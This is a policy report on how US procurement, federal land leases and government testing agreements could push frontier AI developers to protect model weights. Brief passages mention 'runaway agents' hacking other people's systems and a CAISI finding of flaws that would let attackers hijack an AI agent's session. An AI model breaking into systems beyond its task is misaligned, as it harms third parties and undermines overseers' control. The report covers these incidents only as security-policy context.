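Section 1513 applies only to the Pentagon. Mitch and colleagues sketched a scheme, SecureAI Authorization, that would cover purchases by all federal agencies without a new statute. The White House budget office would issue a memorandum extending its rules on secure software to frontier developers. The council that writes the FAR would add a clause requiring any AI system agencies buy to meet the new authorisation standards. A new AI office inside FedRAMP would set the detailed requirements and decide which developers met them.

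Under ordinary FedRAMP, a developer can offer a model through an approved cloud service without applying the full set of controls to the systems it uses to build the model. SecureAI would mainly change this by having assessors examine the developer too. Its tiers would reflect how much damage someone could do by compromising the model during development.

| Tier | Example of the data involved | Security required |
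|---|---|---|
| Low | Personnel and financial records | SL1 to SL3 |
| Moderate | Law enforcement or critical infrastructure security data | SL4 |
| High | Secret and Top Secret data | SL5 |

The FedRAMP office would first choose the tier. The developer would then write a security plan and hire an accredited outside assessor to test its defences. If the office was satisfied, agencies could use the model for a set period, perhaps two years. During that time the developer would scan for vulnerabilities, report incidents and undergo periodic audits. It would also need a new assessment after each major model update, which could be a heavy burden for companies that release new models several times a year.

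A developer that fell short would have to file a plan to fix the problem, with target dates. If it did not carry out the plan, the office could bar it from new federal work or revoke its authorisation, and warn other agencies that used its models.

The design has two weaknesses as a way to protect weights. First, as in ordinary FedRAMP, the tiers depend on how the government uses the model, so a dangerous model would need no more than SL3 if agencies used it only for personnel records. Section 1513 handles that case better because it accounts for the consequences of theft. Second, the High tier requires SL5, which may not yet be achievable. If officials applied the tier strictly, they might have no authorised model for classified work.

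### How RAND rated the alternatives

Mitch and colleagues compared SecureAI with three other approaches. They drew on interviews and case studies of seven security regimes in US industries, including nuclear power, chemicals and health care. Their ratings are judgements, since none of the four approaches has a track record to measure.

| Approach | Security achieved | Likelihood of compliance | Success in limiting the burden on industry |
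|---|---|---|---|
| Binding standards set by Congress | High | High | Low |
| SecureAI Authorization | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Certification run by industry | Medium-low | Medium-low | High |
| Self-regulation with government help | Low | Low | High |

Binding standards do best on security because a regulator could inspect every high-risk developer, including those that don't want federal business. In RAND's example, fines for the worst violations start at $10 million and grow each day until the company fixes the problem. The drawback is the cost to every covered company. SecureAI would be quicker to set up because the government already has acquisition rules to build on, but a developer could avoid it by staying out of the federal market or settling for the lowest tier.

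An industry body could draw on its members' expertise and might win more sincere cooperation. Mitch and colleagues worry that companies under either government-run scheme would do the minimum needed to complete a checklist. But an industry body that relies on voluntary membership can't demand much of its members. Under self-regulation, the government would offer intelligence, staff vetting and test attacks, and the result would vary between companies.

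SecureAI's lower rating for security comes partly from its limited coverage. In RAND's examples, its top tier requires SL5, while the binding standards aim for SL3 and SL4. A developer that wanted Top Secret work could therefore be better protected under the procurement scheme than under the statute.

Any of these schemes also needs a standard that an assessor can check. Mitch and colleagues compared 126 measures from SL2 to SL4 with five existing security standards. They found no detailed standard for several of the measures most specific to weights, including limits on how fast data can leave a system, monitoring of how people and software interact with the weights, and vetting of investors. If the Pentagon borrowed only from NIST's catalogue, its new rule would probably be weakest on these measures. The draft SL5 standard by Thiergart and colleagues could fill part of the gap.

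### How a security preference enters a purchase

Tillipman, writing about government testing of AI models, describes three ways a government preference can become a condition of federal business. The same methods would work for weight security.

Congress can write the preference into a statute. Tillipman's precedent is section 508 of the Rehabilitation Act, under which agencies must buy technology that people with disabilities can use. Vendors had to document that their products qualified, and other large customers began to ask for the same documents. Many vendors then found it cheaper to make every product accessible than to keep a separate federal version. Weight security may not spread as easily, because a developer could guard the government's copy of a model more closely than its own.

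The executive branch can also act formally on its own authority. The president issues an order, the budget office turns it into guidance, and procurement officials turn the guidance into clauses or deviations from existing rules. After President Trump's 2025 order against "woke AI", for instance, the Department of Energy told its contracting officers to add a clause on unbiased AI and declared compliance "material" to award and payment. An agency that declared compliance with weight-protection requirements material would strengthen any later False Claims Act case, although under *Escobar* such a label is evidence of materiality but not conclusive.

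The least visible method is to address weight security one purchase at a time, without a general rule. A contracting officer can include it in the purchase criteria or consider it when judging whether a company is responsible enough to receive a contract. A main contractor can also require it from the developer whose model it resells. This approach can be used quickly, but the next contracting officer may not do the same.

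Informal preferences often become requirements over time. FedRAMP began as guidance from the Office of Management and Budget. Vendors soon needed it in practice to sell cloud services to agencies, and Congress later wrote it into law.

A preference is usually either a pass/fail minimum that a bidder must meet to win, or a scoring advantage that improves a bidder's rating without excluding anyone. Tillipman thinks the scoring advantage is often more powerful at first, because companies adjust to it before anyone announces a mandate.

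### A worked example

Suppose an agency wants a hosted model for five years and three companies bid. It scores each bid out of 100, with up to 60 points for performance and 40 for price. The cheapest bid gets all 40 price points, and the others get proportionally fewer. Now suppose it reruns the competition with up to 20 points for weight protection, 48 for performance and 32 for price.

| Bidder | Price | Performance (out of 100) | Weight protection (out of 100) | Total without security | Total with security |
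|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | $100 million | 95 | 40 | 93.0 | 82.4 |
| Birch | $110 million | 88 | 80 | 85.5 | 84.4 |
| Cedar | $90 million | 75 | 20 | 85.0 | 72.0 |

Birch gets 42.2 points for performance, 26.2 for price and 16 for weight protection, and beats Alder by two points. Alder would have won easily if the agency had not scored weight protection. The agency pays $10 million more and accepts a slightly weaker model in return for better-protected weights.

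Alder would still have won if the agency had made the security score worth less than about 16 points. Next time, Alder could raise its protection score from 40 to 51, as the agency hopes, or it could cut its price to $93 million and leave its security unchanged. Under a scoring advantage, a rich company may therefore choose to lower its bid instead of improving its security.

A minimum protection score removes that option, but its effect depends on where the agency sets it. If the minimum were 60, only Birch would qualify, and it would have no competitor to hold down its price. If the minimum were 30, Cedar would drop out and Alder would still win.

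Many agencies use ratings such as "outstanding" and "acceptable" instead of points, so officials judge the trade-off in writing. Either way, the score is only as reliable as the evidence behind it. In the solicitation, the agency could ask bidders how many employees can read the weights, how fast data can leave the systems that hold them, and what happened when an outside team tried to steal them. The agency would also need to write the winner's answers into the contract as duties, because otherwise Birch could win on the strength of its security and relax it the following month.

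### Would strict terms drive bidders away?

Only a handful of companies train frontier models, so an agency that loses even one bidder may lose access to the best model. Mitch and colleagues gave this as a reason a voluntary scheme can't be very strict. Business groups make similar arguments about other conditions. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Letter to Congress on the Fiscal Year 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) objected to a proposed limit on share buybacks by defence contractors, saying it could force companies to leave defence work entirely, though the Chamber has an obvious interest in predicting this.

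Past behaviour suggests that most suppliers stay. Tillipman observes that contractors lobby, protest and sue over terms but rarely stop working with the government. Contractors responded similarly to GSA's AI clause, saying in July that the draft had improved but needed more changes (Robles, 2026, *GSA’s draft AI procurement rule has improved but needs further reforms*). In August, large technology companies were pitching safety ideas to the White House to keep receiving federal contracts (Tucker, 2026, *As AI models break free, White House works with firms*). Vincent reports that eight companies, including OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, agreed in May to put their AI on the Pentagon's classified networks. Anthropic was absent because of a dispute over military uses of its models, not over security.

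But this evidence comes mostly from terms that require spending and paperwork. SL4 would also slow research, and a company could reasonably refuse that for a contract worth a tiny fraction of the company's value. The rules for classified networks don't show whether companies would accept slower research, because a developer can follow those rules without changing how it works in its own laboratories.

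Tiers reduce the problem by limiting the strictest terms to contracts that need them. A start-up selling a scheduling tool wouldn't have to meet the same standard as a company whose model could plan cyberattacks. Tiers help frontier developers less. They still face the full cost of the top tier if it covers their best models, and letting them choose a lower tier would leave the weights less protected.

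The government could address the cost more directly by paying for security. Congress required the Pentagon's plan under section 1513 to identify funding mechanisms, though the section provides no money. A contractor on a cost-reimbursement contract can normally charge only the share of a company-wide expense that relates to that contract. If federal work made up 2% of a developer's business, it might recover about 2% of what it spent on securing all its weights. To pay for more, an agency would have to buy the security as a separate item. An agency could also provide help in kind, as the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency already do by testing defence contractors' defences free of charge. A developer might value that testing more than a subsidy.

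If an agency required SL4 immediately, it might receive no acceptable bids from OpenAI or Anthropic, because the defences take time to build however much money is available. It could instead give bidders extra points for SL4 measures now and announce a date when SL4 would become the minimum. That would give developers time to build the defences and a reason to start early. They would also have to believe the date, which they may doubt because the Pentagon suspended outside CMMC certificates only four months before they were due to begin.

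## What security can be asked for in exchange for land, power and computing?

A developer can leave a software contract after a few years, but it can't move a data centre. An agency that owns the land under the data centre can therefore ask for security duties that last for decades. President Joe Biden tried this with Executive Order 14141, signed on 14 January 2025, six days before he left office. The order lasted only six months, but it remains the fullest attempt to trade federal land for security at AI developers.

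### How Order 14141 was meant to work

The order, *Advancing United States Leadership in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (2025), told the Secretaries of Defense and Energy to find at least three sites each, if possible, for "frontier AI data centers". A data centre counted as frontier if a company could use it, within a reasonable time, to develop a model that roughly matched the best of its day. The two departments had to invite bids by the end of March 2025, close the bidding within 30 days and announce winners by the end of June. Leases would set targets of starting construction by January 2026 and running at full capacity by the end of 2027.

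Section 4(e) required each bidder to describe the training it planned to do at the site and submit a plan of "lab-security measures", including rules on which people and materials could enter. The term covered any step to protect the data centre and the information inside it from physical, cyber or other threats. Security was one of 16 criteria for choosing a winner; others included financing, labour standards and water use. Officials had to consider the measures a bidder proposed and its ability to carry them out. But the order didn't rank the criteria, so a bidder with mediocre security could still have won because its finances were strong.

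A winning bidder could apply for permits and a lease, and most of the security terms were in the lease. Section 4(h)(iv) of the order required tenants to follow technical standards for cyber, physical and supply-chain security. These standards had to protect property at the site or used in work there, explicitly including model weights. The Commerce Department was to choose the standards through NIST and the AI Safety Institute, which the Trump administration later renamed CAISI.

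The order therefore set no particular security level, and officials could have chosen weak or strong standards. They would have had few options for several of the measures most specific to model weights, because Mitch and colleagues found no detailed standard for them. The order partly provided for this gap by directing the institute to write new security guidelines for training and running frontier models.

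Section 4(h)(v) required companies that owned or operated the data centres to sign a memorandum with the institute on testing the models developed or run there. Testing would have helped officials work out which models most needed protection, though it doesn't prevent theft.

The investor terms in section 4(h)(vi) were stricter. Tenants had to report who was financing the site and the models that ran on it, and had to limit the involvement of anyone the Secretary of Defense or Energy objected to on national security grounds. RAND places investor vetting at SL4. The terms could have been awkward for the industry, which was raising money from the Gulf. According to IFP, for example, Microsoft had announced a $100 billion infrastructure partnership with the investment firms BlackRock and MGX, which is based in the United Arab Emirates.

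Section 4(i) of the order gave the Secretary of Defense a year to issue regulations for computing hardware at military sites, with penalties for violations. The regulations had to include appropriate standards from FedRAMP's high-impact level. The Energy Department would impose much the same rules on its own land. Under ordinary FedRAMP, a dangerous model can qualify at a low level, but the order would have prevented this by fixing the level in advance. Officials would still have had to adapt rules written for cloud services to a private company's chips and servers.

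Tenants would have owed a lot in return. They had to pay fair market value for the land and cover everyone's costs, including the cost of the government's environmental reviews. They also had to obtain enough new clean power to match their electricity use hour by hour, plan to offer spare computing to small firms, and either buy American-made chips or plan to qualify them for use.

The order also had a gap that became important later. Its duties applied to "non-Federal parties", defined as companies that had contracts with one of the two departments, and it allowed a site's owner and operator to be different companies. A developer that rented machines from the owner might sign nothing with the government, and the security terms would then apply to it only if the owner passed them on.

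### What replaced it

President Trump revoked the order on 23 July 2025, before anyone had tested whether a frontier developer would accept its terms. The Energy Department had named 16 possible sites in April but didn't ask for bids until September, and the hardware regulations weren't due until January 2026.

The revocation is a single sentence in Order 14318, published in the Federal Register as *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025). The new order offers much of what developers wanted. For example, data centre projects can qualify for help if they add more than 100 megawatts of demand or have at least $500 million in committed spending. This help can include quicker environmental reviews, loans, grants, tax incentives and access to federal land, and much of it is also available for projects on private land.

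The order requires almost no security in return. It makes leases on military bases "subject to security and force protection considerations", where force protection means keeping troops and bases safe. Agencies must also identify existing financial support in a way consistent with protecting national security. An official who wanted strict terms for model weights might rely on either phrase, but neither requires such terms, and the order never mentions weights.

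### Who is taking the land?

The day after Trump signed the new order, the Energy Department chose four of its 16 sites: Idaho National Laboratory, the Oak Ridge Reservation in Tennessee, the Paducah plant in Kentucky and the Savannah River Site in South Carolina. The Idaho site had nearly 44,000 acres it might lease, according to the Exchange Monitor.

The department's public descriptions of these projects mention security only in general terms. The law firm Holland & Knight (2025) noted that one aim at Idaho was "secure, scalable" computing infrastructure. For Oak Ridge, the Department of Energy's *U.S. Energy Department Seeks Proposals for AI Data Centers, Energy Projects* (2025) listed technological readiness, financial strength and permitting plans as criteria for judging bids, but not security. The full bidding documents may ask for more than the announcement. Sweetspot, a search service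 for government contracts, mentions restrictions on foreign ownership of tenants at one Energy Department site, which would preserve a little of what Order 14141 required of investors.

The Army went further when it offered land at four bases in early 2026. Bidders had to submit a security plan covering cyber, physical and supply-chain risks, according to Strategic Partnerships, a consulting firm. This resembles the plan that section 4(e) required, but the Army told bidders that it aimed to maximise its financial return and would not negotiate the substantive lease terms. A security plan binds a tenant only if the lease makes it binding, and the Army had settled the main terms before it saw any plans.

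| Site | Landlord | Company chosen | Kind of company | Stage announced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fort Bliss, Texas | Army | Carlyle | Investment firm | Exclusive lease talks, March 2026 |
| Dugway Proving Ground, Utah | Army | CyrusOne | Data-centre company owned by KKR and BlackRock funds | Exclusive lease talks, March 2026 |
| Savannah River, South Carolina | Energy Department | Amentum | Government contractor | Lease talks, July 2026 |

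None of these companies trains frontier models. They plan to finance, build or run data centres for others to use, so the gap in Order 14141 would have affected all three projects. The U.S. Army's *Army reaches conditional agreement with private industry for hyperscaled data centers* (2026) says the deals at Fort Bliss and Dugway were not final. NNSA (2026), the Energy Department's nuclear weapons agency, which runs the Savannah River project, likewise says that its choice of Amentum is not a lease award. Any agreement there must still pass "safety and security evaluations", but NNSA does not say whether these will cover a future tenant's models.

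The Army mainly wants computing for itself. 李's *以土地换算力* ("Land for Computing Power"), a Chinese report based on *Financial Times* coverage, puts each Army project at about $2 billion and describes the arrangement as computing in return for land. The Army therefore has good reason to insist on protection for its own data, but less reason to ask how another customer in the same building guards its model weights.

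A newer offer comes closer to the kind of facility needed to secure model weights. On 19 November 2026 the Army invited bids for land at nine bases, including two from the first round, Fort Hood and Fort Bragg. Its first preference for any data centre is a hardened, physically isolated campus built to ICD 705 standards for Top Secret work, according to J News Network's *Army offers land at nine bases for power plants and data centers* (2026). ICD 705 sets the intelligence agencies' rules for rooms where people handle their most sensitive secrets, and SL5 calls for equivalent protection. A developer that trained its models on such a campus would largely meet the physical requirements of SL5, but would still need to isolate its network and control its own staff's access. However, the Army's second preference is ordinary large AI data centres, so a company could win without meeting ICD 705.

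### Special Compute Zones

IFP published its proposal in early 2025, between the two orders. It would create zones where companies could quickly build clusters of at least 5 gigawatts, about 50 times the size of the largest at the time. The zones wouldn't have to be on federal land. IFP also suggested putting them at coal plants that are being retired, in areas with existing nuclear power and in places with good geothermal resources.

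The government's side of the bargain is faster permits and help with financing power plants. IFP argues for the financing help, even though the companies are rich, because building power plants is risky. A gas plant may take about 20 years to pay for itself, while the chips it powers last about four, so a company that may want to move its next generation of chips elsewhere is reluctant to own the plant. For newer technologies such as small nuclear reactors, nobody knows the final cost, so investors demand high returns or stay away. IFP gives the example of the first small reactor with an approved US design, which lost its customers in Utah after its projected costs rose. A federal loan would move some of that risk to the government.

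IFP also wanted the government to use the Defense Production Act to put orders for turbines and transformers ahead of other customers' orders. GE Vernova, the largest maker of gas turbines, had reportedly sold out beyond 2030. Earlier delivery could be worth more to a developer than cheap land, and the developer can't easily buy it without the government's help.

In return, the companies that build, operate and use the data centres would have to invest in enough security to stop the most sophisticated attackers. By naming users, IFP avoided the problem of a developer that rents from somebody else. Its security programme starts with existing standards:

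- CMMC Level 3 and FedRAMP High
- NIST's rules for controlled unclassified information
- the top level of a federal "zero trust" model, under which people and programs get only the access they need for a task
- NIST's guidance on developing secure software, with its supplement for AI
- FIPS 140-3, a standard for hardware that handles encryption

IFP acknowledged that these standards are incomplete and weren't designed for AI data centres. One of them, CMMC Level 3, has also become harder to use because the Pentagon removed it from its own solicitations in July 2026.

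The government would fill the gaps with direct help. Intelligence officers would advise companies on espionage and sabotage, and the NSA would help model likely attacks. The Defense and Energy Departments would help design secure buildings and the networks between them. A government red team, a group that attacks a system to find its weaknesses, would test the finished sites with the most sophisticated known methods. Agencies would screen staff with access to sensitive hardware or data, watch for insider threats, track equipment shipments and inspect devices before they entered the building. National laboratories and defence research agencies would work on chips that resist physical tampering and ways to protect data while a whole cluster is processing it.

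Developers probably need this kind of help to reach SL5, and a list of standards can't supply it. But it would be expensive for the government, which would need people with rare skills. IFP didn't estimate how many.

IFP had three criticisms of Order 14141. The order opened federal land without a proper plan for speeding up permits or dealing with the shortage of turbines. It required clean power, although IFP expected gas to supply much of the electricity in the near term. And its security requirements weren't strong enough to stop a capable state from stealing important models. IFP asked Trump for a new order that would fix all three.

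Trump's order speeds up permits, including those for gas, coal and nuclear power. It also dropped Biden's security requirements without replacing them with stronger ones. This weakened the government's position in any later bargain, because a company that already gets faster permits has no reason to accept SL4 in exchange for them. Agencies could still attach new terms, but only to support they have not yet given out, such as loans.

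Funding would also give the government leverage for longer than permits do. Once a developer has its permit and has built its power plant, it needs little more from the government. If a loan is paid in stages, the government can stop paying when the borrower misses a security deadline. IFP cites the CHIPS and Science Act, which subsidises semiconductor factories, as a precedent. Applicants had to show how they would protect sensitive processes and research data, and the Commerce Department could reclaim money from companies that broke the conditions.

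### How much is federal land worth to a developer?

Speed is worth far more to a frontier developer than cheap land. IFP's figures for the H100, an Nvidia chip from 2022, put the cost of building a data centre at about $45,000 per chip, or $11,250 a year over four years, and power use at up to about 875 watts per chip, including overheads such as cooling. A 1-gigawatt site would therefore hold about 1.1 million chips. Leaving them idle for a year would waste almost $13 billion, while a year's electricity would cost about $600 million. A sensible company would delay buying the chips if it had no power for them, but it would then lose a year of research and sales.

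Federal land may not save time. Leasing it normally triggers a review under the National Environmental Policy Act, which a private project may avoid if it needs no federal money or permit. *Legal and Regulatory Considerations for Data Center Development on Federal Land* (Doran, Morton and colleagues, 2026) adds that the government keeps inspection rights and that tenants must restore the site when they leave. It concludes that building there might be too slow and difficult for an industry growing this fast. At Savannah River, the government took almost ten months after requesting proposals to choose a company to negotiate with. By comparison, xAI said in 2024 that it had built its first large cluster, in a disused factory in Memphis, in 122 days.

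The land doesn't come with power either. In the first Army round, bidders had to plan for at least 100 megawatts of their own generation. In the November round, the Army will reject any data centre bid that doesn't include a power plant. The plant must be able to restore electricity to the base within an hour of a grid failure and maintain it for 14 days. The Savannah River project would have about 2 gigawatts of generation for a 1-gigawatt data centre. The government is therefore asking tenants to supply the power that IFP wanted it to offer them. Tenants at the first four bases also had to arrange their own perimeter fencing, police and fire protection, according to Strategic Partnerships, so a site on an Army base doesn't necessarily include Army guards.

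All these demands compete with security requirements. A company will accept only so many demands for a given site, and the agencies have already made some about rent, backup power and water. If the Army also wants a tenant to meet SL4, it may have to ask for less of something else.

Federal land is becoming more attractive to developers in one respect, because local opposition to data centres is growing. A University of Pennsylvania poll cited in *Map shows Army bases proposed for data center projects* (Cook, 2026) found that about three in five US adults opposed new data centres in their area in August 2026, and that opposition had risen by 12% in roughly four months. IFP counted limited local control as an advantage of federal land, and a developer that keeps losing planning battles might pay a lot for a site its neighbours can't block. But the Army's first notice required tenants to comply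 with state and local laws, and protesters can organise against a federal site too. Shortly before the Army published its November offer, the advocacy group Veterans for Public Lands called for a pause on data centres on public land.

A rule that applied only on federal land would miss most of the places where companies train their best models today, because developers have found plenty of private land. In September 2025 OpenAI said that its Stargate programme had nearly 7 gigawatts of planned capacity and more than $400 billion of planned investment over three years, starting with a site in Abilene, Texas. Microsoft expected to spend $80 billion on AI data centres in 2025. By comparison, the Army's first two projects would together cost about $4 billion.

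This could change if very large projects go ahead on federal sites. SB Energy, a power developer backed by the Japanese investor SoftBank, has proposed a 10-gigawatt campus on and around a former uranium plant in Ohio, J News Network reports. Companies are also interested in working with the Army. Myers (2026) reports in *The Army wants to build a better data center* that a call for ideas drew 200 proposals. But proposals take little effort, and a developer with other sites can wait to see what the lease requires.

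### Research computing

The government also gives away computing time, but not to the companies it would need to influence. The National AI Research Resource, which the National Science Foundation launched as a pilot in January 2024, provides researchers and teachers with computing, data and AI models. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the companies that contributed to the pilot, and a frontier developer that disliked the programme's terms could stop donating.

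Even a full version of the National AI Research Resource would be small by the industry's standards. In 2023 a federal task force proposed spending $2.6 billion on it over six years, about half a percent of the $500 billion that Stargate's backers said they would invest over four years. The programme could reasonably require universities to protect any powerful models they train on its computers. The Energy Department's Genesis Mission, which applies AI to scientific research, involves frontier developers more directly, but as partners who contribute technology.

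### Where the government still has something to sell

The most promising offers are those a developer can't get from a private landlord, such as priority for scarce turbines, federal loans for risky power projects, and direct help against foreign intelligence services. None of these has to be tied to federal land, so security terms attached to loans or turbine orders could also cover the private sites where developers already build.

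The best time to ask for security on federal land is before anyone signs the lease. The Army's first round offered leases of 50 years, and Cook reports that the November round offers 25 with a possible extension. If a lease doesn't require the tenant to protect model weights, the agency may need the tenant's consent to add that requirement later. Bidding for the nine bases closes on 18 January 2027, and until then the Army could still require each winner to pass security duties on to any developer that trains models there.

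## What do testing agreements and research partnerships secure?

Frontier developers also work with the government as research partners. Officials test the developers' models for dangerous abilities, often before release, and scientists at the national laboratories use the models in their own work. The published terms mostly protect what the government lends, such as a laboratory's data, or borrows, such as an unreleased model. They contain very little about how a developer must guard the model weights on its own servers.

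### The testing agreements

In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic each signed a memorandum of understanding with the US AI Safety Institute, which later became CAISI. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* describes the institute's access to major new models before and after release, and joint research on measuring and reducing their risks. President Biden's data-centre order would have required companies on federal land to sign a similar memorandum.

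On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* says officials had also renegotiated the earlier partnerships to reflect the Commerce Secretary's directives and the administration's AI Action Plan, but doesn't explain what changed. Meta was still outside the programme in late June, when the White House publicly urged it to sign, according to Hale's *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'* (2026).

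Some of CAISI's 40 or more assessments covered unreleased leading models. Developers often supply a version with its safeguards reduced or removed, so that testers can see what the model could do for someone who got past its refusals. Experts from other agencies can take part in the assessments.

| Subject | What NIST's May 2026 announcement describes | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Testing before and after release, often with safeguards reduced | Whether CAISI ever holds a copy of the weights |
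| Confidentiality | Support for testing in classified environments | How long officials keep access, and who else may see the results |
| Security | Research to "advance the state of AI security" | Any duty on the developer to protect its weights |

The agreements may contain more. The law also gives confidentiality some protection, since a federal employee who discloses a company's trade secrets without authority can go to prison for up to a year. But that law doesn't address carelessness by the developer itself.

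Outsiders now learn even less than they did in May. A week after President Trump signed his June order on frontier models, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments while agencies implemented the order. Tillipman writes that the testing continued.

An older and weaker arrangement dealt with model weights more directly. In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, made voluntary promises to the Biden White House, set out in *Ensuring Safe Secure and Trustworthy AI* (2023). Among other things, they promised to invest in cybersecurity and insider-threat safeguards for unreleased model weights, limit access to people whose jobs required it, and keep the weights in a suitably secure environment. But the White House created no way to check whether they did, and the only penalty for breaking the promise was some loss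 of credibility.

### Why a model test doesn't check security

A capability test measures what a model can do. Testers might give the model a deliberately vulnerable computer network and record whether it breaks in, how long it takes and how much human help it needs. The results don't show who can read or copy the model's weights, so to find out whether anyone could steal the model, inspectors would need to study the company's defences.

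The results would still help officials decide how much security to require. Section 1513 of the defence authorisation act ties the Pentagon's future standards to the harm that the theft of a model would cause, and nobody can estimate that harm without knowing what the model can do. CAISI is therefore well placed to identify the models that need SL4 or SL5. Unless CAISI hired people to check whether those models have that level of security, someone else would have to do it.

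CAISI has sometimes improved the security of products that use AI models. OpenAI said in September 2025 that CAISI's testers had found two flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a system that operates websites for its users. An attacker could have combined the flaws with another technique to take over the agent's session and impersonate the user. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. The tests made customers safer, but the flaws had no obvious connection to how the model's weights are stored.

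*The Frontier Act* (2026), a U.S. House of Representatives bill from July, includes unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, as well as their alteration or removal, in its definition of a "critical safety incident". A developer could have such an incident even if its model had passed every capability test.

### The June 2026 order

President Trump's Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), gave the Treasury, the Pentagon (acting through the NSA) and Homeland Security (acting through its cybersecurity agency) 60 days to build a new review process. They had to create a classified benchmark (a standard set of tests) for models' advanced cyber capabilities and set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides whether a particular model qualifies, after consulting White House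 and cybersecurity officials.

The benchmark measures only cyber capabilities. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was mediocre at hacking might therefore not be designated, even though its theft could be disastrous.

Developers may then voluntarily ask the government whether a model under development is covered, and give officials access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners". The developer and the government choose these partners together, to help operators of critical infrastructure prepare their defences. This limited release may come some time before the public can use the model.

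Section 3(c) disclaims mandatory licensing, so a developer can decline to share a model early, but it can't opt out of the NSA's assessment (Breaking Defense, 2026). Presumably, once a model went on sale, the NSA could test it even if the company had not volunteered it.

The White House order attaches conditions to the government's early access to a developer's model. They cover secrecy, cybersecurity, insider threats, intellectual property and how the model may be used. These terms seem meant to protect the developer by limiting what officials may do with the model and whom they may tell about it. The wording could also allow duties on the developer, so whether it would have any depended largely on the framework that officials had to write by 1 August.

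### What the unpublished framework reportedly requires

Officials finished the framework for testing AI models by the deadline but wouldn't release it. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) notes that the order classifies the benchmark but not the framework. A White House official replied that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia were among the companies that reviewed the framework at the White House on 4 August. It was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

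People briefed on the meetings described some of the contents to Axios (*Scoop*, 2026). During the 30-day review, the models would stay in high-security environments with detailed access logs, and "employees would be limited from accessing models". Axios doesn't specify whose employees.

In *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, Nolan (2026) takes the phrase to mean the developer's own staff. If so, the framework contains a real security condition, because a company would have to restrict its staff's access to its own model to join the programme. That would resemble part of RAND's SL3. But the phrase could also refer to government employees, in which case it only adds detail to the government's duty to protect the models it borrows. The order fits the second reading slightly better, since it lists insider risk among the conditions on the government's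 access.

Even if Nolan's reading is right, the protection would be brief. Officials reportedly asked companies to submit models that were nearly ready for release, and by then a company may have used the model internally for months. A model that speeds up AI research is useful to a thief long before it is ready for customers. The weights also remain worth stealing after the review ends.

The framework reportedly covers only closed models, whose weights the developer keeps private. This limit makes sense for preventing theft, because nobody needs to steal weights that anyone can download. But it leaves makers of open models unsure whether they can take part, and some told Nolan that customers might prefer "government-approved" closed alternatives.

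Secrecy makes any security terms hard to judge. Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that several senators asked the administration how it would decide which models pose a national security risk, whether independent experts would take part and how a developer could appeal. It makes sense to keep the test questions secret, since developers could train their models to do well on them, but that reason doesn't apply to a rule about access logs. If the rule were public, customers and investors could ask whether a company follows it.

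### How voluntary has the review been?

On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department placed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which took them off the market. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the government then worked with Anthropic to "fortify security" before the models returned, but doesn't specify whether this meant better protection for the weights or better safeguards against misuse by customers. Either way, the government got the improvements after using a legal power to restrict the product, so the case is weak evidence for what a voluntary agreement can achieve.

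OpenAI's experience was milder. At the government's request, it first released GPT-5.6 to a small group of trusted partners on 26 June, then launched it broadly two weeks later. This restricted who could use the model during those two weeks, which is different from preventing copying. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, a critical account from the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, cites the two episodes as evidence that companies now need the government's approval in practice.

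At the end of September the White House returned to promises, with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signing a Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. It calls for internal controls, independent audits and a board-level committee to review progress. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, reports no enforcement mechanism and describes no duty to protect weights. The controls are supposed to stop models from hacking into other people's systems, a response to the summer's incidents with runaway agents. Some of these controls could also hinder thieves. A limit on outgoing data, for example, constrains both a misbehaving model and a human intruder. An auditor could check for such a limit, but Duball describes the audit requirements as broad outlines.

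### Research at the national laboratories

At the Energy Department's national laboratories, the duty to protect a model depends mainly on whose computers run it.

| Arrangement | Example | Who guards the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory staff use a hosted model | Anthropic's Claude at Lawrence Livermore | The developer and its cloud provider |
| The laboratory runs its own copy | OpenAI models on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos | The laboratory |
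| The two sides do joint research | Projects under the Genesis Mission | Whichever side holds the weights, under the project's terms |

Livermore announced in July 2025 that it would offer Claude to its whole staff of about 10,000. A hosted service like this raises the same issues as any other agency's cloud contract. In a more unusual arrangement, OpenAI agreed in January 2025 to put one of its reasoning models on Los Alamos's Venado computer for scientists at the three nuclear weapons laboratories, Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia. Los Alamos later moved the machine to a classified network. The laboratory has to secure that network, and its users need clearances.

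Private contractors run most of the laboratories, and the Energy Department can fine them for mishandling classified information. In 2006 police on a drug call found classified Los Alamos documents in the home of a subcontractor's employee, and the following year the department proposed a $3 million fine for the University of California, which had managed the laboratory. A frontier developer faces no comparable penalty for losing its own commercial weights, though it would bear the commercial loss.

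The Genesis Mission, which Trump launched by executive order in November 2025, connects the laboratories' supercomputers and scientific data in a single platform for AI research. By December, 24 organisations had signed agreements to take part, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and xAI. The order tells the Secretary of Energy to set strict cybersecurity standards for outside collaborators who use the mission's data, models or computing. Collaborators must also pass vetting and follow the rules on classified information and exports.

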